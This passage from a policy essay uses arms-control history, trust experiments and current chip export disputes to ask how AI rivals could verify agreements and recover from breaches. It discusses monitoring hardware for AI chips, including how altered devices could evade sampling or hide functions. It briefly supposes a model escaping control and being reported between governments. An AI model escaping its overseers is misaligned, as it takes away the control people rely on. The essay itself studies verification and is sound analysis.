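The spying probably did more to prevent a recovery. It gave Iraq a better argument for refusing to let UNSCOM return, and governments that already disliked UNSCOM a reason to agree. Gellman concluded that both sides had been right, since Iraq was hiding weapons and the United States was using inspectors' access for espionage. As Coe and Vaynman argue, Iraq's concealment made intrusive inspection necessary, but the espionage made it unacceptable.

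The State Department's spokesman, James Rubin, said Iraq was unique and should not be a precedent, because countries join other arms control arrangements voluntarily. This is a weak defence, because the fear of spying matters more when joining is voluntary. China or the United States could refuse to sign an AI agreement, while a defeated Iraq had inspections imposed on it.

### A successor with its own staff

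The review panel wanted monitoring to resume and to be at least as intrusive as before, but carried out by different people. Governments had lent UNSCOM many of its experts and kept paying their salaries. The panel recommended using UN employees instead wherever possible.

In December 1999 the Security Council followed this advice when it replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission. UNMOVIC's inspectors worked for the UN and owed their duty to it alone. Their pay came from 0.8% of the revenue from oil that Iraq sold under UN supervision, so UNMOVIC did not have to ask governments for staff or money. Its chairman, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to trade any in return. These rules made recruiting harder, because most people who know how to find hidden weapons work for governments. The rules also could not stop an individual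 inspector from secretly reporting home.

Iraq still kept UNMOVIC out for almost three years and let it in only when the United States was threatening to invade. Over the next four months, UNMOVIC carried out more than 700 inspections and had Iraq destroy dozens of missiles that exceeded the permitted range. It found no banned stockpiles, but the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, before UNMOVIC had finished its work. The threat of war explains Iraq's change of mind better than UNMOVIC's staffing rules do, so the case cannot show how far such rules restore trust.

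A simple calculation shows what the rules were meant to do. Suppose an agreement is worth 10 to the country under inspection, and spying by the inspectors would do 40 in damage. The country should accept inspection if it puts the chance of spying below 25%. If a scandal raises its estimate to 50%, it should refuse. Another inspection body could persuade it to accept again by making spying less likely, as UNMOVIC tried to do, or by limiting the damage a spy could do. If that damage were only 15, the country could accept even a 50% chance of spying. The designers of verification hardware for AI are trying to make spying both less likely and less damaging.

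### Chip controls as a grievance

Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export its most advanced AI chips to China. The US government says the aim is to keep the chips out of weapons and military research. But a month before the first rules, Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies. Chinese officials can therefore reasonably think the controls are also meant to hold back China's whole economy.

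The Trump administration has allowed Nvidia to sell China its H20 chip, a weaker model designed to comply with the export controls, and later the stronger H200, while Congress has pushed for tighter controls. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that in July 2026 senators planned to include in the annual defence bill three bills restricting China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment. China's embassy told the United States to stop "blocking and hobbling Chinese companies".

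On 16 November 2026, just before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department extended the licence requirement to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, citing a high risk that chips sold there would reach China. China's foreign ministry called this "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). China's commerce ministry said the extension departed from an "important consensus" between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

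The second complaint could damage trust more. Many states would refuse to sell a rival goods with military uses, so an openly announced export control reveals little about American intentions. Breaking an understanding with Xi would reveal more, but neither ministry specified which understanding it meant. The controls also give the United States something to trade. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that if the United States could check how foreign buyers used its chips, it might not need to ban sales to whole countries.

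### How a chip can report where it is

American chip controls are hard to enforce because chips are small and buyers can resell them. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules.

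One proposal is for each chip to prove roughly where it is. A server sends the chip a message, and the chip answers using a secret key that no other device holds. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the answer arrives after 4 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 800 kilometres, so the chip is no more than 400 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther from the server, but not nearer. Several servers in permitted countries could therefore confirm that a chip was still close to one of them. Tim Fist, a former engineer quoted in TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China*, said the method would show which country a chip is in.

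Bill Foster, a physicist and member of Congress, told Reuters in 2025 that he wanted to stop chips from starting up without a proper export licence. The Chip Security Act, which lawmakers introduced that May, is milder than his original proposal. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would let the Commerce Department choose among signal-based location checks, periodic audits, certificates from American companies that control the chips, and other methods.

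The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* denies that the bill would put kill switches in chips, quoting a clause that says it doesn't require them. A future Congress could change that clause. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft leaves more invasive methods, such as slowing chips down, for later study. China also has reason to distrust the Center's defense of the bill, because the Center's director helped devise MAIM, which involves threats of sabotage.

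*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that engineers have demonstrated timing-based location checks on Nvidia's H100. In March 2026 the American chip industry's trade group still called the bill's methods "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster said Nvidia, a member of the group, had privately told him it could meet the bill's requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this.

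The bill could also fail to stop smuggling. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the blogger Laiba Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits instead of random ones, which would give a smuggler time to prepare. The bill also gives the government a year to impose the requirement. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate's banking committee, signalled support for the chip bills for the first time. By early December Congress had not passed the defence bill.

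### The H20 summons

China objected to chip tracking before any law required it. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia said it would resume H20 sales, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain what the regulator called "backdoor safety risks". A back door is a hidden way into a device or program. The regulator claimed that American experts had revealed mature technology for tracking Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely. It also cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking, according to TRT World (2025).

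Nvidia denied that its chips have a back door giving anyone "a remote way to access or control" them (Fortune, 2025). The regulator published no evidence of one. It may have had another motive, since Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips and a security scare helps Huawei. But American lawmakers had proposed tracking chips, and Foster had proposed a lock, so Chinese officials could cite these plans as grounds for suspicion without finding anything in the chips.

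### The hidden tracker in Claude Code

A year later China made a similar accusation that was partly correct. On 8 July 2026 a vulnerability database run by its industry ministry warned that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, contained a back door that could send sensitive information to a remote server without users' consent. The warning covered versions from April to late June and told users to uninstall or upgrade them. Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude, according to Xiao.

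*Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code 'backdoor' risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded to the warning by saying that people in China were not supposed to be using Claude Code. The week before, Anthropic had confirmed that it had hidden code in the tool to track users' locations, and said it was trying to stop distillation.

This is a better answer to the complaint about access than to the one about secrecy. A company may check where its customers are, and Anthropic had evidence that Chinese companies were copying its models and could have evaded an announced check more easily. But users outside China had the same hidden code on their computers, and a Chinese official cannot tell from Anthropic's motive what else an American product might contain. "Back door" also suggests remote control, whereas Anthropic confirmed only location tracking.

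The episode makes denials like Nvidia's in 2025 less reassuring, because another American company had put an undisclosed tracker in a product to enforce its own restrictions. It does not show that Nvidia was lying.

### How similar hardware could verify an agreement

Verifying an AI agreement would require knowing how chips are used as well as where they are. Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that declared data centres are being used as their owners say, and checking that nobody is using undeclared ones. They describe six largely independent methods. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. The other three use hardware, which could monitor chips without giving an inspector the model or its training data.

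The table compares these three with the two measures proposed for enforcing export controls.

| Mechanism | What it would reveal | Could it stop a chip from working? |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Roughly which country the chip is in | Not by itself |
| Licence lock | Whether the chip has permission to run | Yes |
| Security features inside the chip | What the chip has computed | Only if the designer adds a lock |
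| Device on the cables between chips | Whether their traffic matches the declared work | Only if the designer adds a lock |
| Power meters and other sensors | How hard the chips are working | No |

Inspectors cannot tell a banned training run from a permitted one by power readings alone. They could check a data centre's declaration by having a trusted computer repeat a sample of the declared work. They could then add up the computing power that all the declared work should have used and compare the total with the meter readings. Readings well above that total would suggest that the data centre was also doing undeclared work.

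Baker and colleagues think states could eventually become confident in such methods, but engineers have not yet built or properly tested many of them. The researchers also warn against letting a verification device also serve as an enforcement tool, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any order that disables chips.

### Whether enforcement now helps or hurts later

One argument for tracking chips now is that the technology needs funding, and Congress has an immediate reason to require location checks but none to fund the verification of a treaty that does not exist. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes building a wider system on American export controls in stages, starting with a chip registry, then random audits, and later security features in the chips. Only countries that accepted international safeguards would be allowed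 to import advanced chips.

This plan gives countries a reason to join, but only while they need the chips. China is developing its own, and each new American restriction gives it more reason to do so. An agreement would then have to cover Chinese chips too, and American officials would have to worry about what Huawei might have put in them.

Aarne and Petrie expect commercial security features to fall short of what rivals would need, because chipmakers hurry products to market, their customers cannot easily judge security, and the features are often tied to the maker's other secret designs. A location check that satisfies the Commerce Department could give engineers useful practice but still leave China unable to confirm that the check does nothing else.

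China's reaction so far weakly supports the fear that enforcement will discredit verification hardware. Its regulator cited American tracking proposals when it challenged Nvidia, but the two governments still began talks on AI, and neither has asked the other to accept such hardware. The damage would probably depend on the design. A published location check that cannot disable a chip resembles an ordinary customs rule. A lock that Washington controls would give the US government power over Chinese data centres, and a hidden lock would justify China's suspicions of 2025.

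### Hardware that neither side has to trust

Governments could avoid much of this problem by keeping verification separate from the chips that carry American enforcement features. Baker and colleagues describe devices that sit outside the chip, which both sides could vet and then attach to existing equipment. The same device could monitor Nvidia and Huawei chips, so neither country would have to rely on the other's chip designers.

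Aarne and Petrie suggest basing such devices on open designs that anyone can examine, such as OpenTitan, an open-source security chip. Software and circuit plans are relatively easy to check this way. The tamper-proof case around a device is harder to check, so they propose that each bloc make the cases for the other's chips, or that the two blocs put one case inside another. They warn against letting one bloc make the other's security processor, because the bloc that makes it could deliberately add a flaw and use it to restrict the other's chips.

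Even if a device's design were perfect, a factory might not follow it. Aarne and Petrie recommend that both sides watch production and take apart about one in every thousand finished devices. At that rate, inspectors would have a 63% chance of sampling at least one altered device if there were 1,000 of them, and a 99% chance if there were 5,000. This would deter a state that needed thousands of altered devices to run a banned project. But a spy may need only one to steal a model, and inspectors would have a 0.1% chance of picking it. Sending devices to customers at random would help, because the spy could not choose which data centre received the altered one.

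Letting the host examine the equipment is not enough. Iraqi technicians repeatedly dismantled UNSCOM's relay stations but, if Gellman's account is right, missed the antennas. Rivals would do better to build the devices together and limit what they can transmit, so that a hidden function would have little data to send and no easy way to send it.

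## What the cases share and where they differ

Some rivals signed a treaty within two years of a serious breach, while others still could not agree on inspections decades later. The table compares ten cases. Iran has three rows because three kinds of action against it had different results. The table leaves out mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which no state has tried, and the theft of a frontier model's weights, which nobody has publicly confirmed.

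| Act | Broken promise? | How it came to light | Could the offender undo it? | Damage to verification | Cooperation within about ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret Soviet biological weapons programme | Yes, a treaty | A defector | Only partly in view of outsiders | Severe | Treaty survived, inspections collapsed |
| Soviet nuclear tests, 1961 | An informal pause, openly ended | Soviet announcement | No | None | Partial test ban in 1963 |
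| Krasnoyarsk radar | Yes, a treaty | Satellite | Yes, by demolition | None | START in 1991 |
| Anthropic's dropped promise to pause | Yes, openly | Anthropic's announcement | Yes | None | Too early to judge |
| Iran: covert sabotage, 2009–12 | No | Security researchers | No, but Iran replaced the centrifuges | Slight | Nuclear deal in 2015 |
| Iran: American withdrawal, 2018 | Yes, openly | American announcement | Yes, by rejoining | Indirect, as Iran later cut access | No restored deal by 2026 |
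| Iran: open strikes from 2025 | No specific promise | Immediately obvious | No | Severe | Too early, but bombed sites remain closed |
| Chinese commercial hacking after the 2015 pledge | Probably | Security companies and prosecutors | No | None to damage | Dialogue lapsed, trade deal in 2020 |
| Distillation of American models | Terms of use | Developers' account records | No | Possible, by discouraging outside testing | Too early, but talks went ahead |
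| Files taken from Waymo to Uber's new unit | Yes, by the engineer | A lawsuit | Partly | None | Partnership in 2023 |
| Reported American spying through UN inspectors in Iraq | Misuse of agreed access | Press reports | Partly, by replacing the inspectors | Severe | Four years without inspections, then war |
| Hidden location tracker in Claude Code | No known promise | Anthropic confirmed it | Yes, by an update | Possible, by feeding suspicion | Too early, but talks went ahead |

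Damage can reasonably be called lasting if the two sides failed to restore comparable cooperation within about ten years, or restored it only under threat of force. The Soviet biological weapons programme, the spying in Iraq and the American withdrawal from the Iran deal meet that test, although only eight years have passed since the withdrawal. Cooperation recovered after the 1961 tests, the Krasnoyarsk radar, the early sabotage in Iran and the theft of Waymo's files. The 2015 cyber pledge falls in between, because its dialogue lapsed but the 2020 trade deal covered some of the same theft.

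### Deception

Cooperation often recovered after secret or dishonest conduct, which suggests that lying did not cause the lasting damage. Soviet diplomats negotiated in 1961 while their colleagues secretly prepared to test, and Soviet officials told a false story about the radar for six years. Stuxnet and the removal of Waymo's files were also secret. But the United States left the Iran deal in public, and nobody has restored it.

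The laboratory evidence against deception is stronger. In *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006), 262 people, nearly all aged 19 to 22, played seven rounds of a trust game. In each round a player could keep $6 or pass it to a partner. Passed money tripled to $18, and the partner decided how much to send back. The partner was really following a script that returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later one. Players saw the partner's choice even when they had kept their money.

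Before each of the first two rounds, half the players received a message falsely promising to return $12. Before the third round, some players received an apology, a promise that their partner would always return $9, or both.

Among players who received no message before the third round, those who had been lied to were at first no less likely to pass than the others. By the sixth round they were 36 percentage points less likely to pass, although both groups had seen the same good behaviour. Schweitzer and colleagues estimated that the gap would settle at 37 points.

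A promise immediately raised passing by 58 points among players who had not been lied to, but by only about 7 among those who had. By the sixth round, players who had not been lied to trusted their partner about as much without a promise as with one. The apology had no significant effect on either group.

The 37-point figure comes from a comparison of only 61 people and is extrapolated from a few rounds. There appears to be no direct replication, and related experiments have mixed results. In *The paradoxical decline and growth of trust*, players cut their transfers by about 21 units when a partner stopped reciprocating but raised them by only about 11 when the partner resumed. So trust may not fully recover even when no one has lied.

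Words may also rebuild trust better than the scripted apology suggests. *Building and rebuilding trust with promises and apologies* (Schniter, Sheremeta and Sznycer, 2013) studied real partners. Of those whom investors trusted, 18.8% broke their promises. Before a second game, the promise-breakers apologised and offered better terms, and investing still paid off on average.

The motive for a lie also matters. Four studies described in Chicago Booth's *The Downfall (and Possible Salvation) of Expertise* found that well-meant lies made people more willing to pass money to the liar, because they thought the liar was kind. The same lies reduced trust in the liar's integrity, and that kind of trust is closer to what a government needs when a rival signs an agreement.

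The trust game and the historical cases are more consistent than they seem, because deception probably does most of its lasting damage when an agreement depends on a rival's word. Players in the trust game had to risk their money before they learned what their partner would do, and they had only the partner's record to go on. The United States could watch the Soviet Union demolish the radar, so it did not have to believe officials who had lied about it, but it could not observe the military biological laboratories in the same way.

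### Irreversible acts and harm to people

In these cases, whether an act could be undone did not determine how long it damaged cooperation. The Soviet Union could not undo its 1961 nuclear tests, but a treaty followed within two years. The strikes on Iran cannot be undone either, and their damage has lasted so far, since inspectors have lost track of the enriched uranium. Joe Biden could have reversed the American withdrawal from the Iran deal and wanted to, but the damage from it lasted too.

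Reversibility helped at Krasnoyarsk, where the Soviet Union could make a definite offer to demolish the radar. When a breach can't be reversed, rivals can still settle if the injured side makes up its loss in some other way, as the United States did by conducting its own tests.

Harm to people explains even less about why some acts closed off later cooperation. Attackers killed four Iranian nuclear scientists and engineers between 2010 and 2012, yet Iran signed the nuclear deal in 2015. The American withdrawal from that deal damaged cooperation without directly killing anyone. Deaths can still change domestic politics. The killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh helped Iran's hardliners pass a law they already wanted. The strikes of 2025 killed people and ended inspections, but they also destroyed the plants that inspectors used to visit and came in the middle of negotiations, so it is hard to say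 how much the deaths mattered.

### Failure to admit the act

Krasnoyarsk is the clearest argument for admitting a breach. The Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation, and START followed 21 months later. The biological weapons and Iraq cases also fit, because Russia never gave a full account of the programme and the United States never acknowledged the antennas. Iran does not fit, because neither Israel nor the United States admitted to Stuxnet before the 2015 deal, and their silence probably made it easier for Iranian leaders to negotiate.

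Experiments suggest that an apology can backfire. Schweitzer and colleagues describe a study by Kim and others in which people watched a job candidate respond to an accusation of filing an incorrect tax return. Viewers trusted the candidate more after an apology than after a denial if the accusation was incompetence, but more after a denial if it was dishonesty.

An apology for a deliberate betrayal removes any doubt about the motive. Denial helps only while the facts are in doubt, and satellite photographs showed clearly where the radar stood. An admission also seems to need backing by some action that others can check. The Soviet Union tore down the radar, but Boris Yeltsin's 1992 admission never led to inspections of the military laboratories.

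### Abuse of a monitoring channel

Of the five explanations, abuse of monitoring fits the table best. American intelligence reportedly hid antennas in the UN inspectors' equipment in Iraq, and Soviet and Russian hosts used guided visits to mislead British and American experts. Neither inspection arrangement recovered. In the four cases where cooperation recovered, checking remained possible. Satellites still worked after Krasnoyarsk, aircraft could still collect fallout after 1961, Iran kept admitting inspectors to its declared nuclear sites after Stuxnet, and Uber let an independent expert examine its software.

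Lasting damage can also occur without the abuse of monitoring. The United States left the Iran deal while inspectors were monitoring it closely, and the 2015 cyber pledge had no monitoring.

The explanation is also partly circular. Inspection is a form of cooperation, so anything that ends it will appear to damage cooperation. The difficulty of restarting inspection is more informative. Iraq kept new UN inspectors out for almost three years, even though the UN had given them stronger safeguards against spying. However, Iraq had concealed weapons and Russia still had secrets to protect, so both might have obstructed inspectors who had done nothing wrong.

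### When an apparent offence may be a mistake

Rivals often cannot tell whether an act was deliberate. In their 2012 paper *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber studied this problem with 384 people playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. After each round, the game had a 7/8 chance of continuing. In the main version, the computer had a 1/8 chance of reversing each player's chosen move. Players could see their partner's actual move but not the one their partner had intended.

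If two players both want to cooperate, but each has a 1 in 8 chance of appearing to defect in a given round, the chance that at least one appears to defect in that round is 1 − (7/8)², or about 23%. Over three rounds it rises to about 55%. A player who gives up on cooperation at the first apparent defection by either player will therefore probably do so within three rounds, even with a well-meaning partner. The chance that the same partner appears to defect in two particular consecutive rounds is only 1 in 64.

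Fudenberg and colleagues call a strategy lenient if it does not punish the first defection, and forgiving if it returns to cooperation after punishing. They varied how much cooperation benefited the other player, then estimated what each strategy would earn against the mix of strategies people used. The table gives their estimates for the largest benefit, which was four times the cost of cooperating.

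| Strategy | Estimated points per game |
|---|---|
| Punish after two defections in a row, then forgive | 29.7 |
| Copy the partner's last move | 29.0 |
| Stop cooperating for good after any defection | 24.0 |
| Always defect | 21.0 |

When the benefit of cooperation was 2, 2.5 or 4 times the cost, the most profitable strategy that people used was lenient. It was also forgiving at 2.5 and 4, but not at 2. When the benefit was 1.5 times the cost, always defecting earned the most.

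Leniency can also be exploited, because a rival that knows its first defection will go unpunished has a reason to defect. Strategies that opened with a defection and then behaved leniently would have earned between 0.2% and 6% more than the best cooperative strategies, though hardly anyone tried them.

After 1963, the superpowers declined to quarrel publicly over small leaks from each other's underground nuclear tests. Whether to show similar leniency over distillation is a harder question, because American officials do not know how far Beijing was involved. The Soviet biological weapons programme did not warrant such leniency, because a programme that employed 65,000 people had to be deliberate.

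Later research supports parts of these findings. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in Economics*, repeated 18 experiments and confirmed 11, with effects that averaged 66% of the original size. The entry *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* in FORRT's catalogue of replications records that experiment's replication as a success. But the replication tested only whether people cooperate more when the game makes cooperation sustainable, not whether leniency improves a player's payoff.

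Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, found that people use more lenient strategies when they cannot see each other's past actions clearly. This supports the claim about how people behave, but not the one about what they earn.

Better information can reduce the need for leniency. In Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber's *It's the thought that counts*, players who could see each other's intentions cooperated about as much as players in games without errors. Governments can only state their intentions. Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017), in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, found that stated intentions help less reliably. Most messages were honest, but most players lied at least occasionally. Messages increased cooperation when it was very rewarding but otherwise reduced it.

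Frequent contact may help more. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes an experiment by other researchers in which 94% to 100% of players who could communicate in every round used lenient, forgiving strategies. This modestly supports regular talks between rivals, although these players had much less to hide than governments do.

### What students can show about governments

In the experiment by Schweitzer and colleagues, the partner behaved identically towards deceived and undeceived players, so the false messages explain the later difference between the two groups. Part of the effect may come from lost money, because the messages persuaded more players to pass in the first two rounds. No pair of Cold War cases isolates the effect of deception as well. The result makes it plausible that officials react to lies in a similar way.

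The laboratory experiments cannot show how much a breach of trust would harm later cooperation between states. Players in the trust game risked $6, and those in the repeated prisoner's dilemma took home $22 on average. A government has intelligence agencies, legislatures and allies to consider, and its leaders may leave office before trust recovers. New leaders can also blame a breach on their predecessors, as Mikhail Gorbachev could with the Krasnoyarsk radar, but a student playing seven rounds of a game does not have that option.

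Schweitzer and colleagues acknowledge that the trust game also made trust unusually easy to recover, because players kept seeing their partner's good behaviour after they had stopped trusting that partner. A state that breaks off inspections may not see the other side's good behaviour.

Players in the prisoner's dilemma knew exactly how often mistakes happened and could expect about eight rounds. AI rivals don't know how often they misread each other or how long the race will last. If the first state to build superintelligence could end the contest, overlooking one offence would be much more dangerous for them than it was for the players.

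### Agreements that nobody attempted

Three lasting breakdowns and four recoveries are too few cases to estimate how likely a serious offence is to ruin cooperation. A single event could change the count. If the United States and Iran signed a new nuclear deal in 2027, the American withdrawal would count as a recovery. The acts are also not independent, since three of the seven involve the Soviet Union and two involve Iran. With so few cases, someone could make almost any of the five explanations fit by adjusting the definition of deception or lasting damage.

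Historians also know about these acts only because somebody exposed or announced them. A breach that stayed secret did no harm to trust, so deception probably damages relations less often than the known cases suggest. These cases come disproportionately from places where journalists, defectors or opened archives revealed what officials had done.

Another gap in the evidence makes past conduct look less harmful than it was. A government that deeply distrusts its rival may never propose a treaty, which leaves no failed talks to study. Vaynman's count of about 225 arms control agreements omits those that governments never thought worth attempting, yet these are the cases where a rival's conduct would have closed off cooperation most completely. Researchers could look for them in internal papers where officials rejected the idea of a treaty because of something the rival had done, but governments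 usually keep such papers secret for decades.

The recoveries have other explanations, such as new leaders in Moscow and Tehran, and Uber's sale of its self-driving business. Those changes might have produced agreements regardless of what had happened before.

### Why laboratories may recover more easily than states

Labs in the same country can rely on courts even when they do not trust each other, as Apple and OpenAI are doing. Their government could also require every lab to accept the same inspectors, so that no lab would have to disclose its work alone. No authority could impose shared inspectors on the United States and China.

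People also move between labs much more freely than between rival governments. The former colleagues at OpenAI and Anthropic who tested each other's models in 2025 were better placed than most diplomats to judge whether the other side meant what it said.

Courts still need proof, and a judge dismissed xAI's case against OpenAI for lack of it. Courts also act after the harm, which may be too late if a stolen method helps a rival build a dangerous model. A national government may itself want its labs to race, and antitrust law can limit what those labs agree among themselves.

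These advantages are largely absent when a case crosses national borders. A theft from one company can then quickly become a dispute between governments, as Linwei Ding's theft from Google did.

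## Which acts could be put off-limits

Rival labs can ask a court to enforce a promise, but rival states need rules that each finds worth keeping. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two sets of such rules, which largely held. One protected the satellites they used to check on each other, and the other restricted what their ships and aircraft could do at sea.

### Protecting satellites and banning concealment

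The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) and its companion, an interim agreement on long-range missiles, provided for no inspections. Article XII of the treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from interfering with each other's national technical means of verification, such as satellites, and from using "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification". The interim agreement contained the same bans. Neither country had to change its existing construction practices, so a factory could keep its roof, but neither country could put up a new cover to hide a missile silo.

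The rules suited both governments because each relied on satellites to count the other's missiles, and the Soviet Union preferred satellites to foreign inspectors. The rules were also easy to keep, because both countries could still develop weapons to destroy satellites, provided they did not use them against the satellites used to verify compliance with the treaties.

A government that suspected a breach could raise it in the Standing Consultative Commission, where an American and a Soviet commissioner met in private. Neither could publish the proceedings without the other's consent. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) includes a State Department account of the complaints. In early 1977 the United States observed a large net over a silo at a Soviet test range. Soviet officials denied that the rule against concealment applied, but later removed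 the net. The Soviet Union complained about shelters that the United States put over silos during construction. American officials said the shelters only kept out the weather, but cut their size by almost half and stopped using them in May 1979. Because the proceedings were private, both governments could more easily remove the cause of a complaint without admitting guilt.

American officials also checked their suspicions before making accusations. In 1975 they investigated signs that the Soviet Union had "blinded" American satellites with something like a laser. The satellites had in fact detected large fires along broken gas pipelines.

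Compliance was imperfect. Soviet concealment increased substantially in 1974, and the United States complained. In *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States* (1979), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence credited American pressure in the commission with stopping the increase, but expected the Soviet Union to continue nearly all its existing concealment. The Reagan administration was later reluctant to use the commission and leaked some of its complaints to the press.

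The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) notes that the United States and Russia now have no arms control between them for the first time since 1972. China and the United States have never had a comparable treaty, so a ban on interfering with satellites would be new for them.

### Incidents at sea

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships bumped into each other and made threatening manoeuvres. The Incidents at Sea Agreement required both sides to avoid collisions, stay out of each other's formations and keep a safe distance when watching each other. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it also banned them from simulating attacks, launching objects towards the other side's ships or shining lights at their bridges. In 1973 the two countries extended the ban on simulated attacks to civilian ships.

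The agreement set general rules of conduct rather than minimum distances. The U.S. Naval Institute reports that the two countries could agree only because Soviet negotiators accepted this approach. Such rules leave room for argument, but both crews at sea saw the same manoeuvre and usually knew whose ship had made it.

Complaints went through naval attachés, and the two navies met every year to review them. The United States almost postponed the 1980 meeting. That April, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, it accused Soviet ships and aircraft of eight violations around the USS *Harlan County* in the Barents Sea. A Pentagon legal adviser argued against a delay because the Soviet Union might claim that the United States had broken the agreement, and because the meeting was the place to seek redress (Winkler 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*).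 The American delegation went to Moscow but skipped the lavish outings.

A harder test of the agreement came in September 1983, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner. Soviet ships harassed American and Japanese vessels working to recover the wreckage. Winkler (2016) reports in *Trust Began with a Lie* that the United States protested under the agreement and the harassment stopped.

Both navies risked losing ships and crews, and neither government wanted a captain's mistake to start a war. The Soviet Navy also valued dealing with the US Navy as an equal. In 1985 the US Navy secretary said incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Better relations in the 1970s may explain part of the decline, but the agreement kept working in the early 1980s, when relations were bad. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states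 and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO members that signed such agreements. The US Navy was still holding annual reviews with Russia in 2017.

The Americans also tried to keep spying out of the meetings. Before the first review, in 1973, Vice Admiral John Weinel told the American delegation to take no interest in secrets. An airline then lost the Soviet delegation's luggage, and Weinel falsely told the Soviet admiral that the Americans were still searching it. The admiral, who had apparently expected a search, spent the rest of the visit praising Weinel's honesty.

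### Four tests for an AI rule

The 1972 rules suggest four tests for a rule between AI rivals:

- Can the victim of a breach establish who committed it?
- Does the rule restrain both sides, or mainly one?
- Is it cheap to keep?
- Does it protect the means of reaching and checking a later agreement?

Mazarr and colleagues call attribution a key requirement for punishing breaches of cyber norms. Alberque and colleagues found that modest, clearly defined agreements to announce missile launches have lasted, while broad and intrusive systems often failed because the parties lacked shared security interests. This supports the case for rules that are easy to follow, but a modest agreement may last because it forbids little that anyone wants to do. An easy rule is more valuable if it also protects verification, as the 1972 satellite rules did.

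The table applies the tests to five possible rules.

| Rule | Attribution | Restrains both sides? | Cheap to keep? | Protects a later agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sabotage of training or data centres | Easy for missiles, hard for cyberattacks | Mostly, but the follower loses a way to stop the leader | Yes, unless one side fears decisive defeat | Yes, by making it safer to disclose sites |
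| No theft of model weights | Hard | Formally, but it favours the leader | Not for the follower | Partly, by preserving something to trade |
| No spying through inspections or incident channels | Possible if both sides can examine the equipment | Yes | Yes, because both can spy in other ways | Yes, directly |
| No concealment of large computing sites | Easy once someone finds the site | Mostly | Fairly, but visible sites are easier to attack | Yes, directly |
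| No inducing staff to bring secrets | Possible between labs, harder between states | Yes between labs | Yes, because it is usually illegal already | Only by preserving trust |

The ban on spying through inspections or incident channels is the strongest candidate. Officials would use what they learned only to check compliance with the agreement or deal with the incident. The United States and China could apply the ban to the incident channel they agreed to set up in September 2026, without waiting for an inspection treaty. A government that reported an escaped model would then have its rival's promise not to exploit the weakness or leak the report. The two countries could also copy the Standing Consultative Commission's privacy rule.

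Spying through these channels would still be hard to detect, as the antennas reportedly hidden in the UN relay stations in Iraq show. But the United States and China have other ways to spy on each other, so neither would give up much by not using them for this.

### Visible sites that nobody attacks

A ban on concealing large computing sites could borrow its wording from the 1972 US-Soviet arms control agreements. Neither country could disguise cooling equipment, bury a cluster to hide it or interfere with the satellites used to find it, but they would not have to list their data centres or let anyone inside. The rule would work best for sites of about 100,000 H100-equivalents or more, because inspectors could not reliably find much smaller ones.

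A rule based on motive would cause disputes, because a government that put chips in a mine could say, perhaps truthfully, that it wanted to protect them from missiles. The two countries could avoid some of these disputes by naming forbidden measures, as American and Soviet negotiators did in 1979 when they agreed not to use silo shelters that impeded verification. Even so, the concealment that Mazarr recommends as protection against attack could break such a rule.

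A ban on attacking data centres would weaken the case for hiding them. In 1988, India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and since 1992 they have exchanged lists of them every January, through several crises and a war. An AI agreement could likewise protect only the sites on a list, which would give each country more reason to disclose its sites than a general promise not to pre-empt a rival's progress would.

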